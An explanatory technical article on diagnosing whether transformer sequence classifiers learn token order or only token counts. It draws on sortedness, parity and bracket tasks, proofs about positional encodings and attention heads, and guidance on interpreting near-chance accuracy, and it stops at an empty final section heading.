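# Order or token counts: how to tell what a sequence classifier has learned

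## Sequences, counts and the sortedness task

A sequence classifier is a program that assigns an ordered list of symbols to one of a small number of classes. A spam filter does this with the words of an email. Researchers who study neural networks often prefer artificial lists because they can state the correct rule exactly and compare it with the rule the network has learned from examples. Among the simplest of these tasks is sortedness, in which the network decides whether a list of numbers is in ascending order. A network can score well by comparing the numbers as intended, but it can sometimes score just as well by using how often each number occurs, ignoring their order, or by comparing only the first number with the last.

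### Classifiers and their scores

Each symbol in the list is a token. Tokens are words or pieces of words in a language model, and digits, bits or brackets in the tasks below. Most of the definitions here come from formal language theory, a branch of mathematics in which tokens are called "letters".

The classifier computes a number between 0 and 1 from the sequence, which is its output probability for one of the two classes, say "sorted". *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. The network turns the sequence into a list of numbers, a weighted sum of these numbers gives a score z, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z to a probability. The classifier answers "sorted" if this probability is at least 1/2. A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives about 0.12. Confidence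 is the probability the classifier gives to the answer it chooses, so it is about 0.88 for scores of both 2 and −2, and with two classes it cannot fall below 0.5. Accuracy is the share of sequences on which the answer matches the true label. Chance level is the accuracy achievable without looking at the input, which is 50% when the two classes are equally common.

A network learns its rule in training, when a program feeds it labelled examples and adjusts its weights in small steps to lower a loss. The loss is a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. The procedure that generates the examples defines the training distribution. New examples from the same procedure are in-distribution, and examples from a different procedure are out-of-distribution. If the training lists all have ten digits, a new list of ten digits from the same generator is in-distribution,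 and a list of twenty is not. Correct behaviour on sequences longer than any in training is called length generalisation.

### Transformers, heads and positions

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through one or more layers, in which every position can use information from other positions.

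An attention head draws information from the positions available to it. For a given position, the head computes a weight for each available position. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions. Because the weights depend on the vectors, training can produce a head that puts nearly all its weight on one kind of token. Layers usually contain several heads because a single head averages everything together. Vaswani and colleagues used eight.

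A weighted sum is the same regardless of the order of its terms, so the network needs another source of information about each token's position. The standard solution is a positional encoding, a vector that depends only on the position. Vaswani and colleagues built theirs from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies and added it to the token's own vector, so that a 5 in first place and a 5 in third place enter the network as different inputs. Some transformers also prevent each position from using later ones, which itself provides information about order.

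### Token counts and count-only rules

The token counts of a sequence record how many times each token occurs in it, regardless of position. The sequences 2 5 7 9 and 5 2 9 7 have the same token counts, one each of 2, 5, 7 and 9, but only the first is sorted.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) uses the formal name for a sequence's token counts, the Parikh image. Over the alphabet a, b, the sequences abaa and baaa both have the Parikh image (3, 1). Search engines and text classifiers have long used a similar summary, called a "bag of words".

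A count-only rule depends only on the token counts. Equivalently, it gives every reordering of a sequence the same answer, which is how Sälzer and colleagues define a "counting property". Their simplest example is majority, which checks whether a sequence has more a's than b's. The answer is yes for aab and no for abb, whatever order the letters are in. A crude sentiment classifier that checks whether positive words outnumber negative ones works the same way. Count-only rules can also be complicated. The paper's main theorem is that transformers can compute any rule that combines polynomial inequalities in the counts, such as one that multiplies the counts of three words to detect texts where all three occur.

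A task or rule is order-sensitive if its answer can change when the same tokens are rearranged. Sortedness is order-sensitive because 2 5 7 9 is sorted and 5 2 9 7 is not. These sequences form a count-matched pair, which is a sorted and an unsorted sequence made of exactly the same tokens. A count-only rule must give both members of such a pair the same answer, so it gets only one of them right. Every count-only rule therefore scores exactly 50% on a test set that consists entirely of count-matched pairs.

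### Three tasks

A sequence of numbers is sorted when x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ. Repeats are allowed, so 2 2 5 7 is sorted. Comparing each pair of neighbours is enough to check that a sequence is sorted. This takes n − 1 comparisons, and none can be left out. Without the middle comparison, for example, 5 7 2 9 would pass, because 5 ≤ 7 and 2 ≤ 9.

Any collection of tokens has exactly one sorted arrangement, but four different numbers can be arranged in 24 ways and ten in 3,628,800. Random lists of more than a few tokens are therefore almost never sorted, so an experimenter who wants equal numbers of sorted and unsorted examples has to construct the sorted ones deliberately. The construction method can make token counts predictive of the label.

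The task also exists for bits, where a sequence is sorted if no 1 comes before a 0. *Transformer Heads Looking for Order* (van Doornmalen, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) studies this version. Of the 2ⁿ bit strings of length n, n + 1 are sorted, one for each possible number of 1s. For length four, five of the sixteen strings are sorted, namely 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111. The number of 1s determines the label only when the string is all 0s or all 1s, because every other count also allows unsorted strings.

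By contrast, a count-only rule is correct for parity, the task of deciding whether a bit string contains an odd number of 1s. The answer is no for 0110, 1010, 0011 and every other arrangement of two 0s and two 1s. But the rule is not easy. Changing any bit flips the answer, so a rule that ignores even one position is useless. Sälzer and colleagues cite several earlier results in which transformers learned majority efficiently and parity poorly, although both depend only on counts.

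The balanced-brackets task needs counts and order together. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, state it as two conditions. Write o(j) for the number of opening brackets among the first j tokens and c(j) for the number of closing ones. A sequence of length n is balanced if

- o(n) = c(n), so that the totals agree, and
- o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n, so that no bracket closes before one has opened for it.

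A string of brackets is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and no prefix has more closing brackets than opening ones. The first condition is count-only and the second is order-sensitive. Both `(())` and `())(` contain two brackets of each kind, but the second string violates the order condition at its third token, where two brackets have closed and only one has opened. Sälzer and colleagues observe that many formal languages split into a counting part and an order part. Their example is the set of strings with some number of a's, followed by the same number of b's and then the same number of c's. The order part requires all a's to come before all b's and all b's before all c's, which is sortedness over a three-letter alphabet.

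### One score, several rules

A classifier might use one of these three rules to judge whether a list of four digits is sorted. A count-only rule labels the list "sorted" when no digit repeats. A partial check uses order at only some positions, and here it labels the list "sorted" when the first digit is no larger than the last. The full order rule compares all three pairs of neighbouring digits.

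| Sequence | True label | No digit repeats (count-only) | First ≤ last (partial check) | All neighbours in order (full order rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 5 7 9 | sorted | sorted | sorted | sorted |
| 5 2 5 1 | unsorted | unsorted | unsorted | unsorted |
| 9 5 7 2 | unsorted | **sorted** | unsorted | unsorted |
| 2 7 5 9 | unsorted | **sorted** | **sorted** | unsorted |
| 2 2 5 7 | sorted | **unsorted** | sorted | sorted |

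(Wrong answers are in bold.) If the test set contains only lists like those in the top two rows, all three rules score 100%, so the score gives no reason to prefer one of them. The rules give different answers on the remaining rows. The list 2 7 5 9 is the most demanding of these because it is a hard negative, an unsorted example that differs little from a sorted one, here by one swap of adjacent numbers.

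These three candidates, the count-only rule, the partial check and the full order rule, often come up in experiments on sequences. A network may also memorise examples or use different rules for different inputs.

Li and colleagues created the ambiguity deliberately. Every bracket sequence in their training set meets both conditions above or neither, so a classifier can reach perfect accuracy on this data by checking either the totals or the nesting. The two rules disagree only on strings such as `())(`, which have equal totals in the wrong order, and these never occur in training. Wang and Murfet (2026) use the same task in *Patterning* for the same reason, that several algorithms reach perfect training accuracy on it. A classifier can also do fairly well by checking only whether the first token is an opening bracket. Every balanced sequence begins with one, so this rule gets all the positive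 examples right. It also gets half of Li and colleagues' negative examples right, for an accuracy of 75% with equal classes.

A middling score can mislead in the same way. In *Controlled tasks for model analysis*, Sorodoc, Boleda and Baroni (2021) trained small transformers to answer whether two particular features both occur in a sequence. The best versions reached 87.7%, which suggests a fair but imperfect grasp of the two-feature rule. However, their attention weights were about 0.9 on one feature and about 0.05 on the other, and the networks were answering "yes" whenever the heavily weighted feature was present. Half of the test set is positive, and this one-feature rule gets all of that half right. Among the negatives, half contain neither feature, a quarter contain only the heavily weighted one and a quarter contain only the other. The rule is wrong only on the negatives that contain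 the heavily weighted feature, which make up 12.5% of the test set, so it scores 87.5%.

### Shortcut learning

Psychologists met this problem long before computer scientists did. The horse Clever Hans seemed to understand human language, but he was responding to subtle facial expressions of the people who questioned him and could not answer when he could not see a face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces how his name came to be used in machine learning for models that rely on unintended cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped this case and several others, previously described under separate names such as "dataset bias", as shortcut learning. They also describe rats that seemed to tell apart the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint, a story they heard from a colleague through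 personal communication.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on new in-distribution data but fails when the data change in a way that wouldn't affect the intended rule. Their toy example is a network that sorts pictures into stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules classify these pictures correctly. The network could judge the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or use the location. No in-distribution test can distinguish these rules. When the researchers moved the objects to other corners, accuracy fell to chance, so the network had learned location. The pixel-counting rule closely resembles a rule that classifies sequences by token counts alone.

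Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what people wanted the classifier to learn, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. Counting the 1s is a shortcut for sortedness but the right solution for parity.

A cue may also predict the label in a dataset without a classifier relying on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) discuss MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which one label marks contradiction. The odds of that label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but this doesn't show whether a model trained on the collection relies on the word. To test this, they had a language model rewrite sentences to remove a suspected cue while keeping the meaning, then measured whether the classifier's probability changed. Of ten suspected cues, they confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two older language models with much the same architecture. Similarly, token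 counts may predict the label in a sortedness dataset even though a given classifier is comparing neighbours.

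## What a transformer needs in order to detect order

A classifier can fail to detect whether a sequence is sorted because another rule also fits its training data, or because no setting of its weights computes the right rule. Some transformers give every reordering of a sequence the same answer, however long they train. Others have information about order but too few attention heads to check that order in sequences of every length.

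### A transformer that ignores order

A transformer with no positional encoding can compute only count-only rules if it uses full attention, meaning that every position can draw on every other position, and computes its answer from the average of the last layer's vectors over all positions. Tracing the sequences 2 5 7 9 and 5 2 9 7 through the layers shows why.

1. Without a positional encoding, a token's starting vector depends only on which token it is. A 5 enters the network as the same vector in first place and in second.
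2. An attention head computes its weights from the vectors alone. Suppose that, for the position holding the 5, the weights on 2, 5, 7 and 9 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and that the head averages the numbers themselves. For the sorted sequence the output is 0.2 + 1.0 + 2.1 + 3.6 = 6.9. For 5 2 9 7 the same four terms appear in a different order, and the sum is still 6.9.
3. The rest of the layer is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The 5 therefore leaves the first layer with the same vector in both sequences, and so do the 2, the 7 and the 9.
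4. The second layer receives the same four vectors in both cases, only rearranged, so steps 2 and 3 apply to it as well, and to every later layer.
5. The average of the final vectors is the same for both sequences, and so is the output probability.

The property in steps 1 to 4 is called permutation equivariance, which means that rearranging the input rearranges the outputs in the same way. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves it for a single attention layer, and *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends it to any number of layers by the induction in step 4. Averaging the outputs then gives the same result whatever their order.

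Like any count-only rule, the network therefore scores exactly 50% on count-matched pairs. The proof holds for all weights, so adding data, layers or heads makes no difference. A positional encoding invalidates step 1, so researchers can remove the encoding as a control.

The 50% result also depends on the other two assumptions, full attention and a readout that treats all positions alike. If either one fails, the order of the tokens can affect the answer even when the network has no positional encoding.

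### Reading the answer at the last token

Instead of averaging, classifiers often read the answer from the vector at the last position. By the argument above, that vector depends on the token counts and the last token. The network can then partially check for sorted order by outputting "sorted" when the last token is the largest in the sequence.

This rule does well on count-matched pairs. Suppose each pair has a sorted list of four different digits and a random unsorted arrangement of the same digits. The rule gets every sorted list right. Of the 23 unsorted arrangements, 5 end in the largest digit, so the rule gets those wrong and the other 18 (78%) right. Its overall accuracy is 89%, rising to 95% for lists of ten different numbers. Someone who believed the network had no access to order could easily take such a score as proof of a mistake in the test set.

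Pairs that share their last token, such as 2 5 7 9 and 5 2 7 9, bring the accuracy back to 50%. Another solution is to end every input with the same extra token and read the answer from that token. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) uses this format for other purposes, with a question mark as the final token. In a full-attention network without positional encodings, the vector at the question mark depends only on the token counts.

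### Causal masking

Many language models use causal masking, which prevents each position from attending to later ones. These models are trained to predict the next token, and without the mask they could copy it from the input. Masking also means that the first position can attend only to itself, while the last can attend to the whole sequence. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that attention with such a mask is no longer permutation equivariant.

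*Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) explains that how much information about order reaches the answer depends on the number of layers. In the first layer, the last position draws on the same four tokens in 2 5 7 9 and 5 2 7 9, so its output is the same for both. The first position, however, draws on a 2 in one sequence and a 5 in the other. In the second layer, the last position draws on the first layer's outputs, which differ, so its output can differ. A network that reads only the last position therefore needs at least two masked layers to detect a swap at the start of the sequence. Irie writes that the last output of a single masked layer is the same for any permutation, but this is true only if the last token stays in place. If the network averages over all positions instead of reading the last one, even a single masked layer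 can provide information about order.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) shows how a masked network can compute positions exactly. Every sequence begins with a start token. One head gives equal weight to all the positions available to it and averages a value that is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token. At position t, the head averages over t positions, so its output is 1/t. For a start token followed by 2 5 7 9, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The feed-forward network in the same layer can convert 1/t to t, and later layers can then use the distance between two tokens.

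This proves that suitable weights exist. The best evidence on whether training finds them comes from language models. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compares the perplexity of models trained on the same text with and without encodings. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Causally masked models with 1.3 billion weights had a perplexity of 13.10 without encodings and 13.05 with learned ones, although the best encoding tested reached 12.51. But models that fill in missing words using full attention had a perplexity of 147.18 without encodings and about 4 with them, as expected from the proof above.

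Haviv and colleagues also trained small networks to predict each token's position from its vector inside the masked model. The predictions were no better than chance in the first layer, but by the middle layers they were about as accurate as in a model with learned encodings. When the researchers shuffled the text before a randomly chosen token, the model's average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. They take this as evidence that the model uses its positional information, but the shuffle usually also changes the token immediately before the one to predict, which weakens the evidence. The prediction is computed from the vector at that preceding token, so some of the rise would occur even in a network with no other information about order.

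*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) adds that the 1/t signal is weaker than an explicit encoding of each position. In its experiments, networks without position encodings did poorly on several tasks, even after an extensive search for good training settings.

Causal masking can be enough to detect sortedness, though. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) constructs a two-layer network, with one head per layer and no positional encoding, that recognises sorted lists of real numbers, whatever the length of the list. At each position, the first layer's head finds the largest number so far. The feed-forward network then outputs 0 if the number at that position equals this maximum and 1 if it does not. The second layer's head takes the largest of these outputs, and the list is sorted if the result is 0.

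| | 2 5 7 9 | 2 7 5 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest number so far | 2 5 7 9 | 2 7 7 9 |
| First layer's output | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| Largest output | 0 | 1 |
| Answer | sorted | unsorted |

The first layer needs the mask. With full attention, the head would return 9 at every position of both lists, and the outputs would only mark which numbers are smaller than 9. The network also needs a second layer, because it has to compare each number with its predecessors and then combine the results. A single layer performs one round of attention and, according to *InfoFlow* (2026), can compare each token against the sequence at most once.

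Bollig's idealised heads put all their weight on the largest number, whereas the heads of an ordinary transformer spread some weight over every available position and so only approximate a maximum. His feed-forward network also has to detect exact equality, which it does with a function that jumps from 0 to 1. The construction shows that masked attention can in principle supply all the order information needed to check whether a sequence is sorted, but an ordinary transformer would have to approximate both the maximum and the equality test.

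### One head or two

Positional encodings give even a single layer direct information about order, but the network still has to combine this information into a decision, and one head is not always enough. In September 2026, van Doornmalen and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with two heads can decide whether bit strings of every length are sorted, but that one head is not sufficient. The transformer in their theorem uses ordinary attention followed by a feed-forward network, produces its output at the last position, and must keep the same dimension and weights for all lengths. The one-head result holds for any positional encoding, including encodings that change with the length of the string.

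In the two-head network, one head finds the last 0 and the other finds the first 1. The string is sorted if these are next to each other in that order. To find them, each head computes an attention score for every position and then converts the scores to weights, with the largest score receiving the largest weight. For a string of length n with bit xᵢ at position i, the first head's score is

i·n − xᵢ·n²

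and the second head's score is the same with the opposite sign. The term n² is large enough to put every 0 ahead of every 1 in the first head, and the term i·n then favours the last 0. Reversing the signs makes the second head favour 1s over 0s and early positions over late ones.

For n = 5, the first score is 5i − 25xᵢ. The table gives the scores for 00111 and 01011, which have the same token counts and differ by one swap of neighbouring tokens. The largest score in each row is in bold.

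| String and head | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00111, last 0 | 5 | **10** | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| 00111, first 1 | −5 | −10 | **10** | 5 | 0 |
| 01011, last 0 | 5 | −15 | **15** | −5 | 0 |
| 01011, first 1 | −5 | **15** | −15 | 5 | 0 |

On 00111 the heads pick positions 2 and 3, which are adjacent and in the right order, so the string is sorted. On 01011 they pick positions 3 and 2, so the last 0 comes after the first 1 and the string is unsorted.

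Each head outputs a weighted average of the position numbers. Its largest score exceeds the others by at least n, so the average is very close to the intended position. For 00111, the averages are 1.993 and 3.007. The feed-forward network checks whether their difference is within 0.2 of 1.

Strings of all 0s or all 1s need separate treatment because they have no first 1 or no last 0. On 00000 the heads pick positions 5 and 1, as they do on the unsorted string 10110. Each head therefore also outputs the bit at the position it picks. If the heads pick the two ends and the bits are equal, the string is sorted.

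The proof that one head is not enough begins by fixing the last bit. Each coordinate of the head's output is then a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums with one term for each bit, and all the coordinates have the same denominator. The feed-forward network makes linear comparisons between these coordinates, and the number of comparisons depends on the size of the network but not on the length of the string. Multiplying each comparison by the common denominator, which is always positive, turns it into a linear inequality that compares a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold. Two heads would have two different denominators, and clearing both would produce products of bits, so the inequalities would no longer be linear.

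We still have to show that no fixed number of linear inequalities can separate sorted strings from unsorted ones at every length. Each inequality requires a weighted sum of the bits to reach a threshold. Adding the unsorted strings 00101 and 01011 position by position gives 0 1 1 1 2, and so does adding the sorted strings 00001 and 01111. The two pairs therefore have the same total under any choice of weights. If both sorted strings reach the threshold, at least one of the unsorted strings does too, so excluding both unsorted strings takes at least two inequalities.

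Longer strings contain more of these conflicts. Using Ramsey's theorem, a result about patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large structure, van Doornmalen and colleagues show that the number of inequalities needed grows without limit as strings get longer. This is true even if the network combines its inequalities in a more complicated way than requiring all of them to hold. There are n + 1 sorted strings of length n, and C inequalities have at most 2^C combinations of outcomes. When n is large enough, many sorted strings share one combination, and the same argument applies to them.

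Count-only tasks can be harder for these networks than order-sensitive ones. Rajaraman and colleagues cite a proof by Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga that a one-layer transformer of fixed size cannot compute parity, a count-only task, for every length, even with a feed-forward network after the heads. The same design can check whether a sequence is sorted by using two heads.

The theorem on sortedness does little to explain a poor score. It applies to networks that must be right on every string of every length, while most experiments use a fixed length or a small range. There are finitely many strings of a fixed length, and a large enough feed-forward network can memorise the answers, so a one-head network that fails on lists of ten tokens may be failing for another reason. The proof also does not give the length at which a network of a given size first makes a mistake. It does not imply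 an accuracy near 50% either, since a one-head network could misclassify a few strings and get all the others right. The proof for full attention without positions is much stronger in this respect, because it shows that accuracy on count-matched pairs is 50% at every length.

The one-head result extends to larger alphabets, because a network that recognised sorted lists of digits would also recognise sorted lists of 0s and 1s. The two-head construction is harder to extend, because it checks for a single boundary between 0s and 1s, and a sorted list of digits can have up to nine.

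Although two heads are sufficient, training also may not find the weights in the construction, and a trained network may use more heads than it needs. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports an example from networks that output a sorted list rather than classify one. In one-layer networks with two heads, either head would have been large enough on its own. Yet all 20 trained networks lost most of their accuracy even when the researchers removed the head whose loss did less damage.

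## What accuracy near fifty percent means

A network that ignores order scores 50% on count-matched pairs, but a score near 50% isn't proof of this, because luck, a coding error or an unfinished training run can also produce it. On some test sets, 50% is far below chance.

### Chance level and class balance

A classifier that ignores its input does best by always giving the more common label, so chance level is the share of the larger class. Five different numbers have 120 orderings, and only one is sorted. On a test set of random orderings, a program that always answers "unsorted" therefore scores 119/120, or 99.2%. A program that tosses a coin scores about 50% on the same set, and would reach chance level only if the two classes were equally common.

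The simplest solution is to build a test set with classes of equal size. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compare tasks with different chance levels in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, so they rescale accuracy instead. If a is the accuracy and b the chance level, the rescaled score is (a − b)/(1 − b), which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 99.5% on random orderings of five numbers becomes 0.40, and an accuracy of 52% on a balanced set becomes 0.04.

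Reporting accuracy separately for sorted and unsorted lists also helps. On a balanced set, a network that always answers "unsorted" and a network that guesses both score about 50% overall, but the first gets 0% of the sorted lists right and the second gets about half. Unbalanced training data can lead a network to always answer "unsorted". Only one in 120 orderings of five numbers is sorted, so a network trained on random orderings can get 99.2% of its training examples right by never answering "sorted".

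### Sampling error

Even with classes of equal size, a classifier that guesses at random rarely scores exactly 50%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting every score with its standard error, which measures how much the score would vary across random test sets. For accuracy s on n independent examples, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. Setting s to 0.5 gives the range for random guessing.

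| Test examples | Standard error | 95% range for one guesser | Average score of the best of 20 guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 40–60% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 46.9–53.1% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 49–51% | 51% |

A score of 57% on 100 examples is therefore weak evidence of learning. But a score inside the range is also weak evidence of guessing, because a small test set can easily miss a small effect. Miller gives a formula for the number of examples needed to detect a difference between two models. For one model and a fixed chance level of 50%, it becomes

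n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

where d is the distance from 50%. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the probability of detecting a real difference, known as the power, at 80%. Detecting a true accuracy of 52% takes about 4,900 examples, while 60% takes about 200. With 1,000 examples, a test would miss a true 52% about three times in four.

These formulas rely on a normal approximation, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against for test sets of fewer than a few hundred examples. In their simulations with 100 examples, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The simulations covered all accuracies from 0 to 100%, though, and the problem is small near the middle. An exact calculation for 100 examples shows that when the true accuracy is 50%, the intervals contain it 94.3% of the time. The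 approximation is much worse near the ends. If a network gets 20 out of 20 hard negatives right, its standard error is zero and the interval is the single point 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the two methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84% to 100%.

The simple formula also fails when examples are related. Miller reports a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Making ten unsorted lists from each sorted list may cause the same problem. With count-matched pairs, the formula can instead overstate the error, because a count-only rule always scores exactly 50% on them. A random guesser on 500 pairs, or 1,000 lists, gets exactly 500 right only 2.5% of the time, so a score of exactly 50.0% is a reason to look at the answers pair by pair.

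### The best of several runs

Researchers often train a network several times, with different random starting weights or settings, and report the best result. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that this result should be compared with the best of the same number of random guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k answers right, the probability that all t guessers get at most k right is F(k)^t. On 100 examples, one guesser has a 2.8% chance of scoring 60% or more. With 20 guessers, the chance that at least one does so is 44%, and the best score averages about 59%.

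Yauney and Mimno tested how much this matters by choosing the best of up to 200 prompts for language models on small multiple-choice tasks. In 255 of their 288 experiments, the best prompt beat the usual random baseline, but in 56 of those 255 it did not beat the best of as many random guessers. Their calculation treats the guessers as independent, but twenty networks that have learned the same rule make similar mistakes, so their best score exceeds their average by less than the table suggests. Scoring the chosen run once on a fresh test set avoids the problem.

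### Causes of a score near chance

If chance level is 50% and the test set is large, a score near 50% has several possible causes. The training data may contain no usable signal, or the architecture may be unable to express the rule. Training may be on a plateau, a long stretch in which the loss hardly changes. The labels may be wrong, or the code may read the answer from the wrong place. The network may also have learned a shortcut that does not work on the test set.

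| Cause | Training accuracy | Training on a tiny batch | Identifying observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable signal | Near 50%, or high through memorising | Succeeds | More training data does not improve accuracy on new examples |
| Architecture ignores order | Near 50% on count-matched pairs | Fails on one count-matched pair | Adding positional encodings fixes the tiny batch |
| Training plateau | Near 50% | Succeeds | The same network learns shorter sequences |
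| Faulty labels | Near 50%, or high through memorising | Succeeds | A program that compares neighbours also scores near 50% |
| Faulty readout | Near 50% | Often fails | The network also fails on a trivial task |
| Shortcut removed by the test set | High | Succeeds | Accuracy is high on new examples from the training generator |

Checking training accuracy is the fastest way to narrow down the possible explanations. If it is high, the next step is to test the network on new examples from the same generator. High accuracy on the new examples points to a shortcut, as when Geirhos and colleagues' network classified stars and moons by their location. Accuracy near 50% on them suggests that the network has memorised its training examples.

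When training accuracy is also near 50%, a useful check is to train on a tiny batch, such as just 2 5 7 9 and 5 2 7 9. A working transformer with positional encodings can memorise the two labels, whereas a network that ignores order always gets one of them wrong. The batch has to contain a count-matched pair, because otherwise even a network that ignores order can tell the sequences apart by their counts.

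A faulty readout can fail this check too. For example, a causally masked network that reads its answer at the first position can use only the first token, so it cannot distinguish 2 5 7 9 from 2 7 5 9. Retraining both networks to detect whether a list contains a 9 separates the two faults, because only the network that ignores order can learn this task. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers easily learn to detect whether a symbol occurs, even in sequences much longer than those in training. Failure on such a task is therefore good evidence of a coding error.

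Faulty labels are easy to check for because the correct rule is known. A short program that compares neighbours should score 100% on both the training and the test data. If the code has shuffled the sequences without their labels, the program scores about 50% on balanced data, and if the code has swapped the two labels, the program scores 0%.

Training on shorter sequences helps to identify a plateau, because a network that learns lists of 20 numbers slowly may learn lists of five quickly. A network with no access to order does no better on short count-matched pairs than on long ones. The check is less useful for the one-head limit, because that limit does not rule out success at any fixed length.

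Easier negatives can reveal partial learning. Suppose a network labels a list of ten different numbers "sorted" whenever the first number is smaller than the last. If half the test lists are sorted and the rest are random shuffles, the network gets every sorted list and about half the shuffles right, so it scores about 75%. If each unsorted list is instead a sorted list with one pair of neighbours swapped, the first number is still smaller than the last, so the network gets every unsorted list wrong and scores 50%, even though it still uses order.

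### From "near chance" to "nothing learned"

To conclude that a network with accuracy near fifty percent has learned nothing, we must assume that its true accuracy equals chance level, that learning part of the rule raises accuracy, and that everything the network has learned affects its answers.

No finite test can establish that the true accuracy is exactly 50%. A score of 50.5% on 10,000 examples has a 95% interval of about 49.5% to 51.5%, and a network that classifies 3% of the sequences reliably and guesses the rest would have an accuracy of 51.5%. Networks can learn this unevenly. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), a network learned several parity tasks at once, and its loss on each task dropped sharply at a different time. The combined loss fell over a period 22.6 times as long as the drop on a typical task. An overall score just above 50% could therefore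 come from a network that has learned to classify one kind of sequence and learned nothing about the others.

Partial learning need not raise accuracy, as the comparison of the first and last numbers shows. For an even clearer example, suppose the label is the parity of three bits and a network correctly computes the parity of the first two. Its answer is right when the third bit is 0 and wrong when that bit is 1, so it scores 50% on random strings, the same as a network that has found none of the relevant bits.

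### Hidden progress in parity learning

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) report experiments that contradict the remaining premise, that everything a network has learned affects its answers. They trained networks on sparse parity, where the input is a string of n random bits and the label is the parity of k of them. The network has to learn which k bits matter. With almost every design they tried, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped rapidly.

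Barak and colleagues found evidence that training does not search blindly for the right bits, even when it produces such a curve. In a blind search, some runs would succeed early by luck, but none of their million runs succeeded near the start. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's starting weights, and hardly at all on which random examples it received.

Their explanation is that the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight, favours the relevant bits from the beginning. For example, suppose the label is x₁x₂ in a string of five bits, with each bit written as +1 or −1 so that parity is a product. A single unit starts with all its weights equal to 1, and it outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. With the simple loss that Barak and colleagues use to illustrate this, the first step changes the weight of bit i in proportion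 to the average of x₁x₂xᵢ over the strings with a positive sum.

- For the relevant bit x₁, the product x₁x₂x₁ is just x₂, because x₁ squared is 1. In strings with a positive sum, x₂ is more often +1 than −1, and its average is 0.375.
- For the irrelevant bit x₃, the product is x₁x₂x₃, and its average is −0.125.

The weights of the two relevant bits therefore rise, and the other three fall by a third as much. A single unit cannot compute parity, but its first gradient already separates the relevant bits from the others. The difference is smaller in longer strings, so detecting it takes more examples.

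Barak and colleagues also measured progress during training by recording the largest change in any weight since the start. This change grew steadily while the error was flat, and it behaved differently when they trained on random labels. They proved that an idealised network spends almost all the time before convergence with an error of at least 49%. Most of their experiments used networks simpler than transformers, on short strings with at most four relevant bits. Their transformers also learned sparse parity, but less reliably when each training step used only a few examples.

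Later work found similar effects in transformers on other tasks. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes a small transformer that learned to add up the numbers in a moving window. Its attention shifted gradually towards the right positions before the loss suddenly dropped. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten algorithmic tasks with increasing amounts of computation. The networks learned useful intermediate quantities while the loss was barely improving. Disrupting just one of these quantities could greatly reduce performance, which is evidence that the networks used them.

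A plateau alone is not evidence of hidden progress, because a network trained on random labels also stays near 50% on new examples no matter how long it trains. During the plateau, distinguishing a network that is making hidden progress from one that is not requires measurements inside the network. Training longer answers the question only if accuracy eventually rises.

### Sensitivity and trainability

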